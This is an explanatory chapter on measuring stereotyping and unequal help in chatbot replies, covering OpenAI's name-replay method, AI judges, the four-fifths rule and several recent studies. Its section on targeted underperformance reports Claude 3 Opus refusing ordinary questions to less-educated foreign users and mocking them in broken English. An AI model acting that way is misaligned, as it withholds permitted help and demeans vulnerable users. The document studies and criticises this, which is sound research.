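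A tester can at least avoid hiding the disagreement in an average. Suppose the tenants' charity has the invented chatbot write 200 short stories for a leaflet, each about a tenant who is learning English, and nine such tenants rate them. A majority finds 4% of the stories demeaning, but 30% draw an objection from at least one tenant (invented figures). The caseworker reports both numbers and what the objectors said. For the leaflet, she drops every story that anyone objected to, since she needs only a few and has 140 left. If she were deciding whether the city should withdraw the chatbot, she would want to hear from more tenants, because it would be harder to treat one person's objection out of nine as decisive.

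## Measuring stereotyped differences between replies

Some stereotypes are visible only when replies to different users are compared. A user asked ChatGPT for a joke linking falling Chinese demand for oil to the idea of an "expensive desire". When researchers attached the name Kimberly to this request, ChatGPT joked about wanting a designer handbag, and when they used the name Robert, the joke was about a sports car. Neither joke demeans anyone, and a rater who saw only one would have nothing to object to.

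The pair comes from OpenAI's study of user names, in which Eloundou and colleagues measured how much more often such contrasts follow a harmful stereotype than they would by chance. Their procedure starts from real user requests and reduces an open-ended comparison to one number.

### Replaying real requests under different names

ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent the requests, all in English, between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. Eloundou and colleagues kept only the first message of each chat. They had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the messages so that researchers didn't have to read private conversations. The model proposed subject areas for a sample of 10,000 messages, and the researchers kept nine, including employment, health and travel. Within these areas, the model identified 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, debugging code and writing a story. It then sorted another 11.4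 million messages, about 30% of which fitted one of the tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 messages for each task, plus 100,000 chosen at random, whether or not they fitted a task.

Next they generated new replies for users with different names. For gender, they used the 15 most common women's names and the 15 most common men's names in US birth records since 1960. For race, they used 320 names, 40 for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). For each request, they randomly chose two names from each group and had ChatGPT reply once for each name, which gave four pairs of replies to compare. ChatGPT got the name either from its memory or from the user's custom instructions, such as "My name is Ashley".

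GPT-4o then served as the AI judge. It read the request and both replies and picked one of three statements: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, the opposite assignment would, or neither would.

### The net stereotype rate

A count of the pairs that follow a stereotype would exaggerate the effect of names, because replies vary even when the name stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculate two rates for each request. The forward rate *F* is the probability that a random pair follows the harmful stereotype. The reverse rate *R* is the probability that the same kind of contrast occurs the other way round, with the man getting the reply that the stereotype assigns to the woman. The net stereotype rate is the difference between them, averaged over *n* requests:

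$$\text{net rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(x_i) - R(x_i)\right]$$

If the name has no effect, both replies come from the same distribution, so any pair of replies is just as likely with the texts swapped between Ashley and Anthony. Each accidental stereotype is therefore as likely as its reverse, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels them out in the long run. A small sample can still produce a gap by chance.

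For example, ChatGPT interpreted "ece" in a request for five "ece" projects sometimes as education and sometimes as engineering. It suggested education projects 48% of the time when the user's name was Ashley and 5% when it was Anthony. Suppose that every pair of replies in which one user gets education projects and the other gets engineering projects counts as a harmful stereotype, either forward or reverse.

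| Ashley gets | Anthony gets | Chance | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Engineering | 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% | Forward |
| Engineering | Education | 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6% | Reverse |
| The same subject | The same subject | 51.8% | Neither |

The net rate is 45.6% − 2.6% = 43%, which is also the difference between the two names' shares of education answers, 48% − 5%. This is no coincidence. If *p* is Ashley's share and *q* is Anthony's, then

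$$F - R = p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

When the prompt used "some" instead of "5", ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time for both names. The forward and reverse rates were therefore both 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. A tester who counted only forward pairs would have reported a bias of nearly 5%, even though the name made no difference.

Averaging over requests loses information that a tester may need. Suppose the caseworker compares how the tenants' chatbot replies to native and non-native speakers, looking for the stereotype that non-native speakers need somebody else to handle their affairs. All the figures in this example are invented.

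| Request | Share of requests | Forward | Reverse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing against an eviction | 20% | 14% | 4% | +10 points |
| Getting a boiler repaired | 50% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Giving notice to leave | 30% | 1% | 3% | −2 points |

Weighted by how often tenants make each kind of request, the net rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 points. This small average combines a serious problem with eviction appeals and a slight difference in the opposite direction on another topic. She should report the rate for each kind of request alongside the average. Eloundou and colleagues sorted requests into tasks for this reason.

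### Keeping the judge from knowing too much

In an early version of the test, the researchers told the judge which group had received each reply. The judge labelled nearly every difference, however trivial, a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often called the pair harmful again, contradicting itself. They solved most of this problem by hiding which group had received each reply, so the judge had to work out which reply a stereotype would assign to each group.

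To hide the groups, the researchers replaced each name in the replies with a placeholder, because ChatGPT sometimes addresses users by name. They also removed the few requests that revealed the user's gender or race.

The researchers removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately, because the judge tended to label a pair as biased whenever ChatGPT had answered one user and refused the other. If ChatGPT refuses 1% of requests at random, about 2% of pairs will contain exactly one refusal. Those pairs eventually cancel out, but they would obscure a net rate of 0.1% unless the sample were enormous.

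The judge's answers also depended partly on the order in which it saw the replies. The researchers therefore asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and used the lower of the two probabilities the judge gave to the same verdict. If the judge was 90% sure of a stereotype in one order but 30% sure in the other (invented figures), the pair counted as 0.3 of a stereotype.

### What OpenAI found in 2024

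Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Newer models have since replaced all six. On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model. Rates were highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% for writing a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

Names can strongly affect a few requests even when the average rate is below 0.1%. If one request in 500 behaved like the "ece" one and names had no effect on the other 499, the average would be 43% ÷ 500, or 0.086%. The judge's verdicts seem to reflect more than chance, because GPT-4o mini's reverse rate across the tasks was about a tenth of its forward rate. Random variation alone would have made the two rates equal.

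Harmful racial stereotypes were rarer than gender stereotypes in most subject areas. Travel was the exception, largely because ChatGPT was slightly more likely to recommend restaurants that matched the user's apparent ethnicity. When asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended Asian fusion cooking to a user named Quynh and an upscale American restaurant to a user named Carole.

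The researchers also had the judge score GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. Average scores differed by less than 0.1% between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15% between names associated with different races, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence against a large general gap in quality linked to names, but whole-number scores for single replies are too coarse to reveal slight differences in detail or tone.

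The same method can compare a model with its own earlier versions. Developers train a language model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of replies they want. Eloundou and colleagues tested four models before and after reinforcement learning on 19 sets of requests, chosen partly because they showed bias. For each model, they fitted a line relating its rates after reinforcement learning to its rates before. The slopes were 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, so the final rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

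One of their examples suggests how this may happen. A user typed "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's reply to Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, while its reply to Anthony discussed chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. A name has less opportunity to influence the answer when a model reliably finds the right one. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because OpenAI may have taken other measures against bias at the same stage.

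### Does the judge agree with people?

These stereotype rates depend on what GPT-4o classifies as a harmful stereotype. To check its classifications, the researchers showed online workers about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison. Each pair was judged by 40 people for gender or race and by 50 for style. For gender, half the raters were women and half were men, and for race, half belonged to each of the two groups being compared.

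| What the raters judged | Correlation with the AI judge | Pairs on which both leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The correlation for gender is strong, but the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of the judge's ratings, including extreme ones. Correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than among ordinary pairs, nearly all of which have ratings close to zero. A high correlation also doesn't rule out large errors on single pairs. For example, ChatGPT wrote nearly identical descriptions of a book lover for Kimberly and James, differing mainly in the pronoun. On a scale from −1 (a reversed stereotype) to 1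 (a harmful one), the judge gave this pair 0.94 and the human raters averaged 0.10.

GPT-4o's low agreement with people on Hispanic names undermines the finding that racial stereotypes were rarer, because the judge may have missed or misread them. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies don't agree with people substantially more, but in their own results Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, reached 0.69 on the Hispanic–White pairs, twice GPT-4o's figure. The difference could partly be luck, since there were only 43 pairs, but a tester should try several judges on each comparison before choosing one.

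Even when the judge and the human raters agree that a pair of replies shows a harmful stereotype, the woman may not have received the worse reply. In one example, the user asked what "RRSO" is. ChatGPT gave Robert three guesses, including "Retail Risk & Security Officer", and told Stephanie that it is surgery to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes, which reduces the risk of cancer. The judge rated the pair 0.98 for harmful stereotyping, and the human raters gave it 0.62. Yet Stephanie got a specific medical explanation while Robert had to supply more context, so the stereotype disadvantaged him if he was asking on behalf of his wife.

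### Listing differences that nobody predicted

The net rate covers only contrasts that the judge considers harmful stereotypes. Replies can also differ in ways that nobody thought to ask about, and Eloundou and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find them. It has four steps:

1. **Brainstorming.** The AI model reads seven requests at a time, each with a reply for group A and a reply for group B, without knowing what the groups are. It describes differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each. The researchers repeat this with many random batches.
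2. **Consolidation.** The model turns the descriptions into questions, such as "Which model uses simpler language?", and removes duplicates.
3. **Labelling.** The judge answers every remaining question for every pair of replies, again in both orders.
4. **Selection.** The researchers keep only the differences that are statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

A person then has to decide which of the remaining differences matter. For GPT-4o mini, the judge found that replies to women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting each undecided pair as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Replies to men's names more often included extra context and specific examples. In career advice, replies to women were friendlier in 53.5% of pairs, and replies to men were more professional in 52.1%. Stories for women more often had a heroine, which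 many users might like.

These differences are too small for any user to notice, and the evidence for some of them is weak. The table shows that the judge's ratings of simple language agreed poorly with people's. In one example, a user had asked ChatGPT to correct "I are to finish this". The judge rated an explanation of the verb as simpler than a list of corrected sentences, with complete certainty, but the human raters leaned the other way. The researchers therefore treat their lists of differences as a proof of concept.

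The algorithm is also better at finding common differences than rare ones. If a difference appears in 1% of pairs, only about one in 500 batches of seven pairs will contain it twice. The brainstorming step could therefore miss a chatbot that occasionally told a woman to ask her husband, whereas the net rate would detect it if the judge recognised the stereotype.

### A developer testing its own product

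OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had added the method to its standard evaluations and would use it to inform decisions about releasing models. Outsiders can't reproduce the original figures because the requests are private. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish them, and few others could have assembled a million real requests. But the company also chose the names, the tasks, the definition of harm and the judge, which came from the same family as the models being tested. If GPT-4o's training led it to produce a certain contrast between replies as a chatbot, it might also overlook that contrast as a judge. The comparison with human raters is a partial safeguard, but it would have been stronger if someone other than OpenAI had chosen the pairs.

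Independent testers can repeat the procedure on public collections of chats. Eloundou and colleagues published their instructions for the judge and the text that passes custom instructions to ChatGPT, but they couldn't provide a full simulation of ChatGPT's memory. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, possibly because the text around custom instructions told ChatGPT that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. An outside tester who used that text might therefore measure only about half the effect on users whose names were in memory.

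About 70% of the requests fitted none of the 66 tasks, so only the random sample represents them. The requests came from people who paid for ChatGPT in 2023, who may have asked for different things than today's users do. Replaying only first messages also misses any difference that builds up over a conversation, and changing only the name misses any effect of how people write.

### Asking in a different style

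Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested how the writing style of a request affects models' replies. From WildChat, a public collection of chats, they took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One version had features that linguists associate with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version was direct and neutral. GPT-4 and three smaller open models then answered both versions.

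The woman-associated versions generally got plainer and less formal replies, with the clearest differences in emails and job applications. On a formality score that compares noun-like with verb-like words, GPT-4's replies about emails averaged 60.2 for the woman-associated style and 63.1 for the other. For job applications, the averages were 66.0 and 67.7. The paper's text also reports a significant difference for resignation letters (p = 0.033), but its appendix gives p = 0.239, and there were only 27 letters.

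When the researchers added a man's or a woman's name for the chatbot to sign off with, the name had virtually no effect. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a test of this size could not detect effects as small as one pair in a thousand. Both studies suggest that names matter little on average.

The obvious explanation for the style effect is that GPT-4 mirrors the request, so a chatty request gets a chatty answer. Van Koevering and Field consider this insufficient because the formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails, and no measure of complexity explained more than 34%. But these percentages describe variation among all replies, not the gap between the two styles. If the formality scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 points (an invented figure), the 2.9-point gap would itself account for only about 3.7% of the variation,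 so mirroring could explain the whole gap. Their politeness result is better evidence against simple copying, because the replies were about equally polite even though the woman-associated requests contained at least seven times as much polite language.

The rewriting is another reason for doubt. Human raters scored the woman-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. Rewriting could also change the request slightly. In one example, a student had asked for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. The woman-associated version asked ChatGPT to "guide me on how to write" it, while the direct version said "I need to email my professor". Advice on writing an email will naturally be less formal than the email itself. The rewrites also combined several features in one message, although hedges and tag questions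 are uncommon in WildChat. Some of the studies the researchers cite on how women talk analysed film dialogue.

The study also does not establish that the models treat style as a sign of gender. Van Koevering and Field trained probes on a small Llama model that identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both signals were clearest at the same stage of processing. In the abstract, they take this as a hint of a shared mechanism, but in the body of the paper they describe the two signals as largely independent. The safer conclusion is that these models, all old or small by today's standards, gave plainer replies to anyone who wrote in this style, including men.

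It is also unclear whether readers would think less of the results. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge usually chose the replies to the man-associated style when asked which seemed more authoritative and competent. This is true only if ties are excluded. In 105 comparisons, the judge rated the writer of the reply to the direct request more competent 25 times and the other writer 11 times. It called 67 comparisons a tie and gave two unusable answers.

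Calculating a net stereotype rate for writing style requires a change to OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI could include the user's request in what it gave the judge because the request was the same for both replies. In the caseworker's test, a request in a learner's English would reveal the writer's group, which could bring back the bias that Eloundou and colleagues had removed. The caseworker can give the judge a neutral summary instead, such as "The tenant has received written notice and wants to appeal", and remove any phrases in the replies that repeat the tenant's own wording. She should also check that both requests contain the facts in the summary. Otherwise the judge may count a sensible question about a missing date as stereotyping.

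## Measuring whether some users get worse help

Two replies can be free of stereotypes and still serve one user worse than the other. Suppose the invented tenants' chatbot correctly tells a native speaker that she has 14 days to appeal against an eviction, but tells a Polish tenant that he has 21. A judge looking for stereotypes would see nothing wrong, and the Polish tenant would appeal a week late. OpenAI's 2024 tests found no significant difference in average quality when only the user's name changed. Researchers have sometimes found larger gaps when they told the model more about the user or changed the request itself.

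### What to record

A tester can compare groups on five kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | What the tester records | Invented failure by the tenants' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of replies whose facts match an answer key | It gives the wrong appeal deadline |
| Refusal | Share of requests that the system declines | It won't discuss eviction |
| Completeness | Share of replies with everything the user needs in order to act | It gives the deadline but not the form |
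| Tone | Ratings of respect or condescension | It explains the form as if to a child |
| Sum or action advised | The amount or choice that the reply recommends | It tells one tenant to claim back £600 of her deposit and another to claim £300 |

A gap in accuracy between user groups means that one group is getting worse help, but a gap in the sums they are advised to claim may not. A tenant who is told to claim £300 has lost nothing if that is what her landlord owes her, so the tester first has to work out the right sum for each tenant.

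Looking at one outcome can also hide a gap in another. Suppose 100 tenants from each group ask about eviction (invented figures):

| Tenants | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Non-native speakers | 70 | 10 | 20 |

Among replies that contain an answer, 85% are right for native speakers and 87.5% for non-native speakers, so non-native speakers seem to get slightly better help. Out of all requests, 85% from native speakers and 70% from non-native speakers get a right answer. The second calculation is the one that matters to a tenant who needs an answer, because it also counts the requests that didn't get one.

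### Difference, ratio and the worst-off group

Once a tester has a success rate for each group, she can compare the rates in several ways. If group *A* gets a good reply with probability *p<sub>A</sub>* and group *B* with probability *p<sub>B</sub>*, then

$$\text{difference} = p_A - p_B \qquad \text{success ratio} = \frac{p_B}{p_A} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{1-p_B}{1-p_A}$$

Suppose the tenants' chatbot answers 90% of native speakers' questions correctly and 80% of non-native speakers'. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the two success rates is 0.89. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags ratios below 0.80, so the chatbot passes even though non-native speakers get wrong answers twice as often (20% versus 10%). Their success rate could fall to 72% without breaking the rule, and they would then get wrong answers 2.8 times as often as native speakers.

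The rule is lenient here because success is common, but it is much stricter when success is rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the callback rates differed by only 3.2 points, but their ratio was 0.67 (6.45% divided by 9.65%), well below the threshold.

The four-fifths rule was written for hiring and comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count, and larger ones may not when the numbers are small. The rule was therefore a guide for deciding which employers to look at, and an employer could still defend a test by showing that it was relevant to the job. The rule has had less practical force since April 2025, when an executive order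 directed federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote such claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. These employment rules don't govern a chatbot that explains eviction, and passing at 0.89 doesn't clear the city legally or morally.

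Differences and ratios share another weakness, which is that a developer can improve them by making the system worse. Suppose the supplier offers the city two updates (invented figures):

| Version | Correct for native speakers | Correct for Polish speakers | Correct for Vietnamese speakers | Largest gap | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 84% | 70% | 20 points | 0.78 |
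| Update A | 78% | 76% | 70% | 8 points | 0.90 |
| Update B | 98% | 90% | 76% | 22 points | 0.78 |

Update A passes the four-fifths rule and more than halves the largest gap without helping any group. Update B helps every group but widens the gap, and it worsens the error ratio even more. Vietnamese speakers now get three times as many wrong answers as native speakers, and under Update B they would get twelve times as many. Only a measure that tracks the worst-off group's score (70% now, 70% under Update A and 76% under Update B) favours Update B, but that measure ignores every other group. The caseworker would do best to publish every group's rate and say which comparison she used to reach a verdict, and why.

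### Wrong answers and refusals

In 2024, one leading chatbot could give much worse answers to foreigners with little schooling, at least in an artificial test. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. It used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One biography described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who writes that he speaks English "but not fancy, yes?"

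| Share of questions refused | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude's refusal rate tripled when users were described as both foreign and having little schooling, though neither trait alone raised it much. A tester who looked at each trait separately could have missed this. A tester who relied on the four-fifths rule could also have missed it, because Claude still answered 89.1% of these users' questions, compared with 96.4% when no biography was given. The ratio of those rates is 0.92, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

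When Claude refused, it withheld information that it gave other users who asked the same questions. It declined to tell a less-educated Russian when ovulation usually occurs, saying the question had nothing to do with fishing or old cars. The researchers judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

The results for accuracy are more mixed. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less-educated and non-native users. On SciQ, in an experiment that varied only education and country, Claude got 95.6% right with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less-educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in that experiment. Llama's SciQ score fell with every biography, but it fell further for the highly educated American (to 67.4%) than for the less-educated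 one (to 74.3%), which looks more like distraction than prejudice. On TruthfulQA, Llama did better for the less-educated Iranian than with no biography.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up seldom occurs in ordinary use, and that the biographies a language model wrote for them are caricatures that may exaggerate the results. They also chose countries where they expected unequal treatment. When they adapted real biographies of doctoral students instead, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries, while Claude did worse for Iranians and better for Chinese users. Developers have long since replaced all three models. The experiment is good evidence that a model can withhold an answer it would give to somebody else, but it doesn't show how often current chatbots do so.

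### Less fluent requests and missing details

Most learners of English reveal their level to a chatbot only through their writing. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) measures how that writing affects the answers they get. The researchers collected real requests for help with writing tasks, such as emails and summaries, and used a language model to translate the Chinese ones into English at set levels of fluency. Each translation had a level from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 variants. The researchers tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a random sample of 5,000 variants. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 against a clean translation of the request.

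Each one-point rise in a dimension of fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 in the quality of the answer. Content and mechanics mattered most. One point makes little difference, but a beginner is usually weak in several dimensions at once. If the effects add up, as the researchers' regression assumes, a request scoring lowest on all four of its dimensions would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a request scoring highest on all four. The researchers left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points, and the city in the tenants' example had decided that a gap of 0.20 meant too many missing steps.

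In the three fairly small models that Zhou and colleagues tested, users' spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the answers, but weak organisation and vocabulary did. This is a loss for someone who wants a job application letter because her own English is poor, since the letter will share some of the weaknesses she hoped to hide. Simpler words might help a tenant who asks what an eviction notice means.

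The size of these effects is uncertain. A language model wrote the variants, all from Chinese originals. Human readers gave a sample of them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some answers may have scored badly because the request had lost a detail. The judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's (0.55). In a check on pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, which suggests the dimensions are hard to separate.

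Users who switch languages altogether can get even worse help. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put voters' questions about ten US states to six chatbot models in English and Spanish. Analysts compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources.

| Outcome, all six models | English | Spanish | Spanish ÷ English |
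|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% | 0.77 |
| Neither outdated nor wrong | 88% | 82% | 0.93 |
| Refutes a false or misleading claim | 91% | 89% | 0.98 |

The same chatbots fail the four-fifths rule on completeness but easily pass it on the other two outcomes. About 64% of the fall in fully correct answers came from replies that were accurate but left out details such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Leaving out a deadline can harm a voter as much as giving the wrong date, because either can cause the voter to miss it. When asked whether people can vote by post, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

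The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. One possible cause is that some replies cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. Only a third of those replies were complete, and fewer than a tenth of the Spanish ones were. The gap in refuting false claims may be small partly because journalists had already debunked many of the chosen claims at length.

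De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once per model and language, so the figures for individual models are rough. They also picked states whose rules had recently changed or caused controversy, where errors are more likely. A test before the 2024 election found a similar pattern, with incorrect information in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, according to Fortune (2024). Its error rates aren't comparable with those of De la Fuente and colleagues, because it counted a broken link as an inaccuracy. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini did about equally well in both languages, while Mixtral, Llama and Claude had the widest gaps.

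### When different advice is a loss

A tester who finds that men and women get different financial advice still has to show that one group's advice is worse. This is harder than showing that an answer about voting rules is wrong, because there is no official answer to how much of their savings a person should put into shares.

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o to advise invented Indians who differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and where they lived. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, savings and monthly income before and after following the advice. Mahajan added the three together as "total resources". These are the results for profiles without a district or caste:

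| Estimated total resources, in thousands of rupees | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice, mean | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Before the advice, median | 25 | 27 | 8% |
| After the advice, mean | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| After the advice, median | 100 | 120 | 20% |

The means are much larger than the medians because GPT-4o assumed that a few people, mostly old, were rich. Its average guess at the wealth of a 70-year-old was about 50 times its guess for a 25-year-old. The likely explanation for the final gap also depends on which average is used. By the means, 99.3 of the final gap of 123.3, or 81%, existed before the model gave any advice, whereas by the medians, the groups started almost level and moved apart afterwards.

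GPT-4o guessed that women owned less than men, and women in India do own less on average. Mahajan cites men's higher figures both as a sign that the estimates are realistic and as evidence of bias. They can be both, so the guesses alone can't show that anyone was harmed. Harm would come from the advice, if a woman who hadn't stated her income got a plan that was too modest for it. An AI judge found that the model more often steered men towards investing and starting businesses, and women towards cautious saving and community support, but a count of keywords found little difference in the topics covered.

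The gap in mean resources after the advice shrank to 7.9% when the profiles named a district. Mahajan infers that the model relies less on gender when it knows where somebody lives. Another explanation is that the profiles with districts described only young people, for whom the model assumed little wealth in either group.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used real people's requests rather than invented users. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice and sent those of 952 to GPT-5.2. The model recommended putting more into diversified share funds when a man had written the request. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. As with the caseworker, more of the gap came from what men and women had written (about two-thirds) than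 from the label (about a third). Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

The label also has a small effect in other models. Foltyn and Olsson, in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, changed a single word, "man" or "woman", in requests to 33 models, which advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in share funds than men. Giving the model more information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than safer investments (an invented figure), a woman who followed this advice would end up with about 2% less after 30 years but take slightly less risk. Whether that is a loss depends on how much she minds risk, which the model can't infer from the word "woman".

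The part of the gap that comes from the requests is harder to judge. Recommending fewer shares to a woman who writes that she hates losing money respects her wishes, but recommending fewer to a woman who didn't know what to ask for arguably lets her down. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the requests came from men. But following the advice would bring most people, including women, closer to what economists recommend than their present habits do. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 saved by age 30. A measure of the gap alone would therefore not show whether a woman gained from the chatbot, since she could gain and still gain less than a man.

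Sometimes the difference between two users affects what the right answer is. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 97 real questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. They added short biographies that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height. Claude scored the replies on seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour.

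On a safety scale of 0 to 100, replies to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher in two models and 25 points higher in the third. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 points. Replies to Black and Asian users were about equally safe. Counting refusals would have missed these gaps, because the models refused only 0.04% of the time.

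People of any weight can have an eating disorder, so a heavier user from such a forum who gets risky diet advice is getting worse help, and the remedy is to make those replies safer too. The size of the gap is less certain. The biographies gave a target BMI as well as a current one, and a very low target is itself a warning sign, so the models may have been responding to the target as much as to the current BMI. Claude also saw the biography when it scored each reply. One clinician mostly agreed with a sample of its scores, but the sample included only replies to questions without a biography, so it can't show whether Claude would rate the same advice equally for a thin user and a heavy one.

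### Tests that found little or nothing

Researchers have long run such tests on librarians. In a 2006 audit, librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to emails signed with African-American or Arab-sounding names, although a study published in 2023 found largely equal service in the United States. Wang, Clark and Peña, who recount this history in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), ran a similar test on three small open models playing a librarian. The emails asked, for example, how to upload a CV or recover a password, and their signatures suggested twelve combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

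The researchers trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the words in the reply, rather than rating the replies. If no classifier can beat chance, the replies probably don't differ systematically in their wording. No classifier beat chance for race or ethnicity. For sex, one model's replies differed in one of the two library settings, and the difference came from the greeting. A different greeting doesn't harm the reader unless it is rude or wrong, so this difference caused no evident harm.

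The result is reassuring about wording but is weaker evidence about quality. The researchers point out that replies that use the same vocabulary may still differ in accuracy. For example, "within 14 days" and "within 21 days" are almost identical to a classifier that counts words. Some of the names were also a weak signal of race. The researchers assigned race in proportion to census records, so an occasional sender called Wang counted as white or Black, and no model could have reacted to a race that the name didn't suggest. This makes the test realistic, but a real effect is harder to find.

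When a model makes a decision about somebody, the loss is easier to define, because a rejected applicant doesn't get the interview. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B make 7,909 decisions about invented people: whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or treat a patient's case as urgent. Only the names changed, to suggest white, Black or Hispanic men and women. The benchmark tests third-person fairness, but it is only a modest test of "agents", because the models gave each decision in a single reply and didn't carry any of them out.

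Morla and colleagues examined 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Their main statistical test found a difference between the groups in four, all in hiring. In each, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The test found no significant difference in lending or medical triage. The researchers treat the hiring effect as real but very small, and they warn that the test wasn't designed to show which group comes last.

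They also calculated the four-fifths ratio, which fell below 0.80 in one of the 34 combinations. Claude Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applications with white men's names (50%) and 31 of 48 with Black women's names (64.6%), a ratio of 0.77. Advancing one more application with a white man's name would have raised the ratio to 0.81, enough to pass.

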